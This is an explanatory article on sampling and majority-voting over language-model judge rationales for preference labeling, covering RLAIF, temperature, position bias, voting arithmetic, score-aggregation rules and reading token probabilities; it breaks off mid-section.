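# Sampling and voting over judge rationales, and what AI preference labeling costs

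## How language models label preferences, and why they are asked more than once

Preference labeling means recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat models need these labels in bulk because they train their models toward the kind of response that people prefer. Paid annotators did the labeling at first, which is why the training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, the AI company Anthropic replaced part of that feedback with a language model's judgments and called the result reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLAIF as a default by now and puts the price of an AI label below one cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one.

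A language model that labels preferences is called a *judge*, and one prompt with its two candidate responses is a *comparison*. Many judges write out their reasons, the *rationale*, before giving a *verdict* of first response, second response or tie. The same judge may give a different verdict when it is run again on the same comparison. Some teams therefore collect several verdicts per comparison, count each as a *vote*, and combine them into one *label*. Each vote takes time and money, so these teams need to know when extra votes improve the labels and when they only repeat the same mistake.

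### From a prompt to a training run

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) documented the whole process at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. One of their examples compares two summaries of a Reddit post whose writer adopted two kittens, learned that they had a parasite, and wants the adoption fee back. Summary 1 mentions the agency's disclaimer about vet bills and names the parasite, Giardia. Summary 2 is two sentences long and covers only the fact that the kittens have a parasite and the question of whether the owner can get reimbursed.

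The judge, PaLM 2, receives a description of what makes a good summary, then the post and both summaries, then a request to explain which is better. It writes a rationale that averages 61 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A program appends the rationale to the original prompt, adds the words "Preferred Summary=", and reads the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. The program rescales these two probabilities to sum to one, which gives a label made of probabilities, called a *soft label*. It then repeats the procedure with the summaries in reverse order and averages the results. If the judge gives Summary 1 a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the stored probability for Summary 1 is 0.7.

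Labels like this one train a *reward model*, a second and usually smaller model that reads a prompt with one response and outputs a score. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Training adjusts the scores to bring this probability close to the label. A soft label of 0.7 leads to a gap of about 0.85 between the scores, while a label that only names the winner keeps widening the gap. In the last step, the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model toward responses that score well. On summarization, Lee and colleagues found that people preferred the output of the model trained on AI labels to that of a baseline without this training 71 percent of the time. With human labels the figure was 73 percent, and the difference was not statistically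 significant. They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge score responses from 1 to 10 during training.

Labeling jobs now often don't read token probabilities. Lambert writes that the judge more commonly explains its reasoning and then selects an answer. With the prompt that came with MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts, the judge gives a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. Commercial providers also tend to withhold the probabilities. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and could not get probabilities from most of those providers. A developer who wants a soft label from such a judge can run it ten times and store 0.7 if seven of the verdicts favor the first response, so repeated runs can be useful even if they don't improve accuracy.

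### Why a second run can give a different verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the program that runs it draws one at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called *greedy decoding*. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one different word near the start can lead to a very different rationale.

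In the kittens example, the PaLM 2 judge picked Summary 1 at temperature 0 for its accuracy and coverage. At temperature 1, it picked Summary 2, and its rationale was that this summary includes the Giardia diagnosis, which actually appears only in Summary 1.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how common such reversals are by running two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 comparisons. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their comparison. The comparisons were hard because both responses were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so the figure mixes random sampling with the effect of order. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report less consistency. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge they tried on MT-Bench, gave the same judgment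 in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but not all. At temperature 0, the share of departing verdicts fell to 2.8 percent for one of Yagubyan's judges and 7.9 percent for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the provider's servers, which round numbers slightly differently from one batch of requests to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can determine which one is chosen. If this second test also shuffled the responses, their order would account for some of the remainder too.

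The order in which a judge sees the two responses also has a systematic effect on its choice. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18 percent of comparisons. The smallest model did so in 56 percent. The largest model tended to favor the summary shown first, while the smaller ones tended to favor the second. Newer judges are less affected by order, but the problem remains. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges in both orders at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off. The median judge changed its verdict on 9 percent of MT-Bench comparisons and on 17 percent of those in JudgeBench, a harder set.

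The standard remedy is the *order swap*, which runs the judge on every comparison in both orders and combines the two verdicts so that a preference for one position cancels out. This doubles the number of runs. Rerunning the judge in a single order doesn't remove the bias, because a judge can be very repeatable and still badly biased. In Norman and colleagues' test of 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but had the strongest position bias.

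### Voting comes from arithmetic

Greedy decoding plus an order swap would seem to be enough to get a steady answer, and Lambert mentions temperature 0 as a common trick for this. The case for sampling several rationales comes from a different kind of task, school arithmetic. Earlier work had shown that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and the usual practice was to decode those steps greedily. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 chains of reasoning per problem and kept only the most common final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent with no further training.

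They explain this by saying that correct chains reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states the same assumption, that wrong reasoning paths are likely to be diverse and to end in random errors. Suppose ten chains work on a problem whose answer is 18. If four reach 18 and the other six each reach a different wrong answer, 18 wins the vote even though most of the chains were wrong.

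A judge comparing two responses can only pick one of them or perhaps call a tie, so its wrong verdicts mostly agree. If six rationales out of ten are faulty, most of those six will name the same wrong response, and that response wins the vote. Voting can still help when there are few possible answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. But the judge then has to be right more often than wrong on the comparison at hand. This isn't necessary in arithmetic, where wrong answers can be spread over many values and the correct one can win with less than half the votes.

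The other difference is that a word problem has one answer that anyone can check, while preferences are opinions, which differ from person to person. Annotators agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time on the summaries that Lee and colleagues used. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators struggled to keep their own preferences consistent, particularly on harder comparisons. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement of this kind limits accuracy on the older preference test sets to 60 to 70 percent.

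### Human agreement and the benchmarks

Researchers usually evaluate labels by *human agreement*, the share of comparisons on which the label matches the human preference. They first convert each soft label to the option it favors, so 0.6 and 0.95 count the same. Lee and colleagues' best prompt reached 78.0 percent agreement on summaries. They compared this with the 73 to 77 percent agreement among annotators, which slightly favors the judge because they had kept only the summary comparisons on which the annotators were confident.

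A label can also match people's choices more often than two people agree with each other, simply because of arithmetic. Suppose 85 of every 100 people would choose the first response. Two people picked at random then agree 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), while a label that names the first response matches the choice of 85 percent of people. The judge doesn't have to notice anything that people miss to get this result. On comparisons like this one, no label can score above 85 percent on average, however many votes went into it.

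Agreement figures depend heavily on whether ties are counted. Human experts on MT-Bench agreed with one another in about 63 percent of cases with ties and 81 percent without them. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, uses these figures as its reference point. The 21 judges of Norman and colleagues matched the experts in 79 to 85 percent of cases, excluding ties. Norman and colleagues consider such numbers inflated and prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). They report that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. Chance cannot explain all of that drop, because with the chance rate they give, one third, 85 percent agreement yields a κ of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure excludes but their κ appears to include.

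A judge's agreement with human opinion is also a poor guide to whether it can recognize a correct answer. On MT-Bench, the open model Llama 3.3 70B scores 84.1 percent, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 84.8 percent. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, Llama scores 66.4 percent and Claude scores 95.6 percent.

Two other benchmarks recur in experiments on voting. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to avoid the ceiling on older test sets. It pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response in chat, safety or reasoning, and the rejected one often has a checkable flaw, such as a bug or a false statement. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the best judges in Norman and colleagues' test reached about 95. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 mostly new prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model must find the one right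 response among four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The sixth tests whether the model rates equally correct answers about equally. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

### What a labeling job has to decide

A job's *judge compute* is all the tokens and processing used for judging. It can be used in several ways, most obviously to collect more votes. With an order swap, each vote takes two passes, so 16 votes per comparison took 32 passes in Lee and colleagues' setup. The same compute could instead go toward longer rationales. In their experiments, asking for a rationale rather than none raised agreement on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 percent with brief instructions, and from 77.4 to 78.0 percent with detailed ones.

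A developer can also use a larger model as the judge, which made a much larger difference. Agreement was 62.7 percent for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8 percent for the middle one and 78.0 percent for the largest. Another option is to train a judge to write a rationale and then score or choose (a *generative reward model*), or to use a *direct labeler*, which gives a verdict or score without a rationale.

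The labeling job can then combine the votes by counting winners, averaging probabilities, or fitting weights on a *calibration set*, a small batch of comparisons that people have labeled.

Comparisons need not all get the same number of votes. In Yagubyan's data, one run nearly settled 14 of the 29 comparisons, with 2.9 percent of verdicts differing from the majority. In the other 15, an average of 23.6 percent differed. Yagubyan grouped the comparisons by this rate, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, collecting the same number of votes for every comparison would use about half of them on verdicts that hardly ever change.

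## What repeated sampling can correct and what it cannot

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict with probability 0.7 on every comparison, and each vote is an independent draw. Three votes produce the right label if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are. Two right votes and one wrong one have probability 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, and the wrong vote can come first, second or third, which adds 0.441. The total is 0.784. For any odd number of votes n, the same reasoning adds up every way of getting more than half of them right:

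P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here p is the chance that one vote is right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k votes out of n. At p = 0.7, a majority of five votes is right 84 percent of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. At p = 0.3, those figures fall to 16 and 10 percent, because the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single vote.

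Condorcet published this result about human voters in 1785. It assumes that the voters are independent and that each is competent, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that these two premises are in basic tension. Repeated sampling is a clear example. Two rationales for the same comparison are independent in that the program draws each one without using the other. But the same judge reads the same two responses both times, and if it tends to overlook a bug in one of them, most of its rationales will overlook that bug. An accuracy of 70 percent over a dataset doesn't mean that the judge has a 70 percent chance of being right on each comparison.

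### Each comparison has its own p

In a more realistic model, each comparison has its own p. Voting pushes the chance of a correct label toward 1 when p is above one half and toward 0 when p is below it. Suppose p is 0.95 for 60 percent of comparisons, 0.6 for 20 percent, and 0.2 for the remaining 20 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Comparisons | 1 vote | 5 votes | 15 votes | No limit |
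|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with p = 0.95 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 20% with p = 0.6 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 100 |
| 20% with p = 0.2 | 20.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All together | 73.0 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 80 |
| If every comparison had p = 0.73 | 73.0 | 87.4 | 97.3 | 100 |

Going from one vote to five gains 2.9 points on the easy comparisons and 1.7 on the middling ones, but loses 2.8 on the hard ones. The net gain is 1.7 points, whereas applying the formula for identical comparisons to the average accuracy would give an expected gain of 14. The middling comparisons improve slowly. At p = 0.6, it takes about 65 votes to get the right label 95 percent of the time.

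More votes can even lower accuracy. Take out the middling group, so that three quarters of the comparisons have p = 0.95 and one quarter has p = 0.2. One vote is then right 76.3 percent of the time, three votes 77.1 percent and five votes 76.4 percent, and accuracy goes on falling toward 75. Three votes already correct most of the errors on the easy comparisons, while the hard ones still have some right labels left to lose. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out the best number of votes for a mixture of this kind. If a share α of the questions has p₁ above one half and the rest have p₂ below it, the best number is about

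K* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

in the cases where accuracy rises and then falls. The mixture here gives 2.5, so three votes in practice. They also saw the rise and fall in real data, when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions in high school physics.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, checked both models of voting against real judge votes. They sampled Qwen3 and MiniMax judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons, and on 894 comparisons from another set, PandaLM. The formula that assumes identical comparisons missed the observed accuracy of the vote by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. They then let p vary between comparisons according to a beta distribution, which needs one extra number, ρ, the correlation between the errors of two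 votes on the same comparison. ρ is 0 if all comparisons have the same p and 1 if every further vote repeats the first. This correction reduced the median error to 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively. They estimated ρ from the same votes, so the close match is partly due to fitting.

On LLMBar, ρ was high, at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. The worked example with three groups has a ρ of only 0.45, so it overstates how much voting would help judges like these. Under the beta model, a judge with 73 percent accuracy and a ρ of 0.7 would reach only 73.6 percent with five votes.

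### Random error and settled error

A judge's wrong vote is a *random error* if the judge usually gets that comparison right, and a *settled error* if it usually gets it wrong. In the three-group example, a single vote is wrong 27 percent of the time. Random errors account for 11 of those percentage points (3 from the easy comparisons and 8 from the middling ones), and settled errors account for the other 16. Unlimited voting eliminates the random errors but raises the settled errors from 16 points to 20, because the judge no longer gets any of the hard comparisons right by luck.

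A judge that nearly always repeats its answer has little random error for voting to remove, whatever its accuracy. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, judges made 402 decisions that had human labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its built-in reasoning off, made the same decision in all three runs 99.0 percent of the time and was right 75.6 percent of the time. A vote over those three runs could change at most 1 percent of the decisions, while about 24 percent were wrong. Similarly, in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the people, and five runs did no better than one for the group that the model represented worst.

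Yagubyan calculated that the majority of 11 runs matches the majority of 50 runs with 95 percent probability on average, and that the most variable comparisons need 15 runs. These figures show how many votes are enough to find the verdict the judge usually gives, but they don't measure whether that verdict is right.

Unanimous votes are weaker evidence than they look for the same reason. If every comparison has the same p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ) (*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, 2026). Only the size of the lead matters, so an 8 to 6 vote is as reliable as a 2 to 0 vote. With p = 0.73, five identical votes would be right 99.3 percent of the time. In the three-group example, five identical votes are right only 88 percent of the time, and nearly all of the unanimous mistakes come from the comparisons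 with p = 0.2.

To estimate how much of a judge's error voting can correct, a developer can draw about 20 votes on each comparison in a calibration set and compare the average accuracy of single votes with the accuracy of the 20-vote majority. The difference is roughly how much accuracy voting can add. If it is one percentage point, drawing more votes won't help much.

### Small models on hard science questions

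The most detailed measurement of settled error comes from a study of question answering rather than judging. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7. For every question, Bahuguna compared the chance that one random answer is right with the chance that the majority of 64 is right. Bahuguna drew the hypotheses from 47 of the questions and fixed the thresholds before testing them on the other 151.

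Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the losses were mostly small and the gains were few but large. On a question that the model gets right one time in ten, voting can lose at most 10 points. If the model instead picks the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong options 20 percent of the time, voting can gain up to 60 points. The largest gain on any question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest loss was 47.

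Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly lower than on the questions where its answers varied most. Llama's results deserve less weight because its single answers were barely better than guessing among four options.

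Voting cannot hurt most comparisons when a judge's accuracy is above 75 percent, so Bahuguna's headline result cannot hold for a judge that good. With two possible verdicts, voting does harm only where p is below one half, which means a single vote is wrong more than half the time. The share of comparisons that voting can harm is therefore less than twice the judge's error rate. For a judge with 80 percent accuracy, that share is below 40 percent. Llama 3.3 70B has 66.4 percent accuracy on JudgeBench, which puts the limit at about 67 percent, so a result like Bahuguna's is at least possible there.

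The mechanism does carry over, and it also applies to stronger models, which make fewer mistakes but repeat many of them consistently. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90 percent of financial questions correctly. For 60 percent of their errors, the models' answers were at least 80 percent consistent across reworded versions of the question.

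### How to draw the votes

The *temperature* has to be high enough for the rationales to differ. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the others. Within the usual range, the exact value seems to matter little for judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how well AI agents use software tools, the judges' accuracy varied by at most 0.6 points across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the agreement of Llama and Gemini with human scores hardly changed between 0.1 and 1.0. However, the GPT-5.4 models accept a temperature setting only when their built-in reasoning is off, and Google advises against changing the temperature for Gemini 3.

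*Half of the votes should use each order of the two responses.* Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. If all six votes use one order, the majority is right 99 percent of the time when the better response is first and 32 percent when it is second (counting a 3–3 split as half right), for an average of 65 percent. Three votes in each order are right 79 percent of the time, at the same price. The judge's average probability of picking the better response over both orders is 0.65, so with enough votes split this way the label will be right, whereas votes that all put the better response second would settle on the wrong one. An even number of votes makes the split exact but allows ties, which a labeling job can store as ties or as a soft label of 0.5.

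Splitting the votes doesn't correct every comparison. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, their average is 0.45, so adding votes makes the wrong label more likely.

*Rewording the prompt* between votes is optional and less predictable. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten comparisons with each of two judges. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, so some of what looks like settled error can depend on the wording. Spreading votes over several wordings averages p across them. That average may lie on the right side of one half when p for a single wording does not, but it may equally lie on the wrong side. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the general point that varied prompts help a majority vote only if they make the right answer the most probable one.

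In other tasks, this kind of variation can greatly improve a vote just by spreading the wrong votes over more answers. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, had a small Qwen model sort lists of words and shuffled the input list between calls. The shuffling spread out the wrong votes and raised the vote's accuracy by 21.1 points, but single answers were no more accurate than before. Li and Li also calculate an extreme case in which 30 percent of answers are right, 10 percent are invalid and the rest are wrong. A vote of 16 succeeds 7.4 percent of the time if all the wrong answers are identical, and 88.7 percent of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 answers. A judge choosing between two responses can pick only one wrong response, so rewording can help it only by making right verdicts more frequent.

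### Two baselines for a vote

An experiment on voting needs a baseline, either a single greedy run, which most people would use if they weren't voting, or a single random sample drawn at the same temperature as the votes. The two baselines can differ considerably, because sampling at a higher temperature changes the quality of each rationale before any votes are combined.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) measured both. Four models read 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematical reasoning, and judged whether each student had met each of two or three criteria. Three human raters had judged the same 2,100 cases. The table shows how well the models agreed with the majority of the raters, corrected for chance (Cohen's κ).

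| Model | One run at temperature 0 | One run at temperature 1 | Seven votes at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Seven votes improve GPT-5.4 Nano's result by 0.197 over the greedy run, but one random sample already provides 0.186 of that gain, so a developer can get nearly all of it from a single run. For GPT-5.4, voting gains 0.013 over one random sample, but that sample is 0.007 worse than the greedy run, so switching from an existing greedy setup to voting gains only 0.006. Across all four models, Frohn found no significant gain from increasing the number of votes.

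No general rule predicts whether the baseline with sampling or the one without it will be stronger. When the judges in *Rating Roulette* checked summaries for factual consistency with their articles, runs without sampling did slightly worse than the average sampled run for all three models, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) reports larger differences in both directions. On its measure of top choices for Madrid, Gemma 4 E4B scored 69.2 percent with greedy decoding and 55.9 percent with sampling, while Qwen 3.6 35B scored 79.4 percent with greedy decoding and 90.1 percent with sampling.

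The single-sample baseline needs no extra runs, since it is the average accuracy of the votes already drawn. The greedy baseline needs its own runs, preferably several, because verdicts can change between runs even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature 0 on 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The verdict changed at least once on about one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. These reversals largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but on a calibration set of 200, they would typically make measured accuracy vary by about a point from run to run, which is as much as voting often gains. If the voting judge is run on both orders of each comparison, the greedy judge should be too. Otherwise the measured gain from voting includes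 the benefit of swapping the order, which two greedy runs, one per order, would also have provided.

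## Combining verdicts without labeled data

The most common rules for combining several votes into one label use only the votes, without weights fitted on human labels. If each vote is just for the first or second response, these rules all give the same label. Their results can differ when the judge gives scores, declares ties or attaches probabilities to its verdicts.

### Six rules applied to the same votes

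Suppose a judge votes nine times on each comparison, scoring both responses from 1 to 9 in each vote. In one comparison, response 1 gets a 7 every time. Response 2 gets a 9 in four votes and a 6 in the other five, whose rationales mention a bug in the code, so response 1 wins 5 to 4. In another comparison, response 1 gets a 7 and response 2 gets a 6 in all nine votes, so response 1 wins 9 to 0. In the table, x stands for one response's scores, x̄ for their mean, and n for the number of votes.

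| Rule | What it compares | 5 to 4 split | 9 to 0 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | number of votes each response wins | 5 and 4: response 1 | 9 and 0: response 1 |
| Median | middle score after sorting | 7 and 6: response 1 | 7 and 6: response 1 |
| Mean | x̄ = Σx / n | 7 and 7.33: response 2 | 7 and 6: response 1 |
| Sum of scores | Σx | 63 and 66: response 2 | 63 and 54: response 1 |
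| Probability of outscoring | P(1 scores higher) − P(2 scores higher) | 0.11: response 1 | 1: response 1 |
| Risk-averse mean | x̄ − √(Σ max(x̄ − x, 0)² / n) | 7 and 6.34: response 1 | 7 and 6: response 1 |

The mean picks response 2 in the split comparison because each 9 is two points above response 1's score, while each 6 is only one point below it. The sum picks the same winner as the mean when both responses have the same number of scores. If response 1 were missing two of its nine scores in the 9 to 0 comparison, its sum would drop to 49, below response 2's 54, but its mean would still be 7.

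The risk-averse mean subtracts a penalty for scores below a response's own average. Response 2 averages 7.33, and its five 6s are each 1.33 below that, so its penalty is √(5 × 1.33² / 9), or 0.99. Response 1's scores are all the same, so it has no penalty. Whether response 2 should lose depends on whether the bug is real, which nobody can tell from the scores.

If the judge scored the two responses in separate runs, the scores have no natural pairing. The probability that one response outscores the other then comes from comparing each of response 1's nine scores with each of response 2's nine, for 81 pairs.

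A majority vote that stores only the winner gives the same label for a 5 to 4 split as for a unanimous 9 to 0. So does the median, because the median scores are 7 and 6 in both comparisons. The probability of outscoring distinguishes the two. Adding 1 to it and halving the result gives response 1 a soft label of 0.56 in the split comparison and 1 in the unanimous one. For the mean, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides the average score difference by the average size of the difference plus its standard deviation. The same rescaling then gives 0.44 and 1. A soft label of 1 is overconfident, because a judge can make the same error in every sample.

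The rules also treat ties differently. Suppose three verdicts favor the first response, two favor the second and four are ties. "Tie" is the most common verdict, so it wins the vote. If the verdicts are coded as 1, −1 and 0, the median is 0, which is also a tie. The mean is 0.11, which favors the first response. The mean produces a tie only when equal numbers of verdicts favor each response.

When a vote is tied, a labeling job can keep the tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, does this when it combines verdicts from eight judges. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) instead add up the log-probabilities of each tied answer's tokens and keep the answer with the highest total. For closed models, they ask the model to choose. They tested this on question answering, where their main proposal was to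 have each vote rank all the options. Ranked votes add nothing when there are only two responses, because naming the better one already ranks both.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling verdicts

If the judge answers without a rationale, a program can find out how its verdicts would split without sampling any, by reading the verdict token's probabilities as Lee and colleagues did after each rationale. Because a judge may write the same verdict in several ways, with or without a leading space for example, the program adds up the probabilities q of all the tokens that mean "first" and of all those that mean "second":

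P(first) = Σ q(tokens for first) / [Σ q(tokens for first) + Σ q(tokens for second)]

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this formula for yes-or-no verdicts and describes a sampled verdict as a one-bit reduction of the result. If the judge's probability for the first response is 0.7, the share of ten sampled verdicts that favor that response has a standard error of 0.145, so 0.6 and 0.8 are both common. Reading the probabilities once gives 0.7 directly.

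Wang, Zhang and Choi tested ways to use such probabilities. Their judges, GPT-4o and three small open models, scored each response alone, scored both together or picked the better one. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases across judges, prompts and test sets. The table shows their results on RewardBench when the judge scored each response alone from 1 to 9, without giving a rationale.

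| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole score | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Probability of outscoring | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 79.9% |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for the two responses in 17 percent of comparisons, and a tie earns half credit. On those comparisons, the mean picked the right response 72 percent of the time. Scoring 72 percent instead of 50 on 17 percent of the data accounts for 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gap. On the remaining comparisons, the two rules were about equally accurate.

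A finer scale also reduces ties, but it helps less. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's median scores tied in 9 percent of comparisons instead of 17 percent. The median's accuracy rose to 85.2 percent, while the mean's fell to 86.7 percent. The risk-averse mean's lead over the plain mean is too small to rely on. On MT-Bench, the risk-averse mean was 0.2 points ahead with GPT-4o and 0.1 points behind with Llama.

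These judges date from 2024, but a newer test had a similar result. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 9B, to score summaries, translations and chat responses. In most usable runs, ranking responses by the mean of the score distribution matched human raters more closely than ranking them by the most likely score. Neither experiment compared the two rules on large judges with built-in reasoning.

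#### Which judges expose their probabilities

A developer who runs an open model can read the probability of every token, but commercial interfaces return far fewer. OpenAI's gave Wang, Zhang and Choi only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and *Auditing the Judge*, from November 2026, still mentions a commercial interface with the same limit. Twenty tokens are enough for two verdicts, but on the 99-point scale without a rationale, the scores among those tokens accounted for only about 90 percent of the probability.

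*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that frontier judges offered through commercial interfaces don't expose token probabilities. Since access differs between providers, a developer should send a test request to the exact model before planning a job around its probabilities.

Even with access, the first token may not be a verdict. If the judge is about to start an explanation, a program that compares only the two verdict tokens will still return a winner. Villuri and colleagues measured how often this happens with five small open judges told to answer with one character. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of comparisons, in at least one of the two response orders. Across 924 such comparisons, swapping the responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7 percent of the time, almost always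 because the program had picked whichever response came first. When the judge could finish writing, the verdict reversed 47.5 percent of the time.

Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the ten tests, because the judges were close to guessing on these comparisons either way. The share of comparisons on which the most likely first token is a verdict is easy to check without human labels. Small details of the prompt can change this share a lot. For Qwen3 8B on JudgeBench, it rose from 51 to 68 percent when the verdicts were "1" and "2" instead of "X" and "Y".

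This shortcut does not work with models that always reason before answering. In *SLMJury* (2026), such models used all ten of their allowed tokens on reasoning and never reached a verdict.

Other models put nearly all the probability on one verdict. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses models to check the memory of AI agents, looked for the words "yes" and "no" among the 100 most likely tokens. With Gemma, 84 to 99 percent of scores were at the edge of what this window could measure, so the probabilities added almost nothing to the verdict itself. If neither word appeared, the program excluded the case and counted it as an error rather than storing 0.5, which would have made a failed reading look like a close decision.

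### A single rationale hides the judge's uncertainty

In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment, asking the judge for a short rationale before the score made its probabilities much more concentrated. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the rationale reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from 0.103 to 0.039. When GPT-4o picked the better response instead of giving scores, the rationale reduced it from 0.065 to 0.002.

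Using the mean improves accuracy less when the scores are less spread out. After a rationale, GPT-4o was 87.4 percent accurate using the mean and 85.1 percent using its most likely score, a gap of 2.3 points compared with 4.0 without a rationale. When judges gave scores and the mean was used, leaving out the rationale improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But small judges that picked a response directly were often more accurate with a rationale. Using the mean, Llama was 74.2 percent accurate with a rationale and 68.6 percent without one.

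*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that may answer that the evidence is conflicting, offers an explanation. By the time the judge reaches the verdict, it has already committed itself in the rationale, and the verdict token only copies that decision. The remaining uncertainty is about which rationale the judge would write if it ran again. In symbols, with r running over all the rationales it might write:

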